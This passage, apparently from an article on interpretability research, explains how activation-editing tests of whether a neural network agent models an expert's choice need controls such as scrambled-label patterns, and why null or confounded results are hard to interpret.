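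Any large enough edit might disrupt the agent, so this test also needs a control. In one of Eftekharizadeh's models, a pattern of activity closely tracked the expert's supposed choice (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and editing it had a larger effect on the model's explanation than editing a random pattern with similar statistical properties. But when the same procedure fitted a pattern to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the expert's choice, editing that pattern produced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on what the original pattern was supposed to represent.

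A fourth model passed one version of this test, but either of two confounds could explain the result. The edits being compared were of unequal size, and changing which option the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer.

If an edit has no specific effect, the tester can conclude only that this method did not find a causal model in use. The network may store the information in a form that the method can't detect, or in a part that the tester did not examine.
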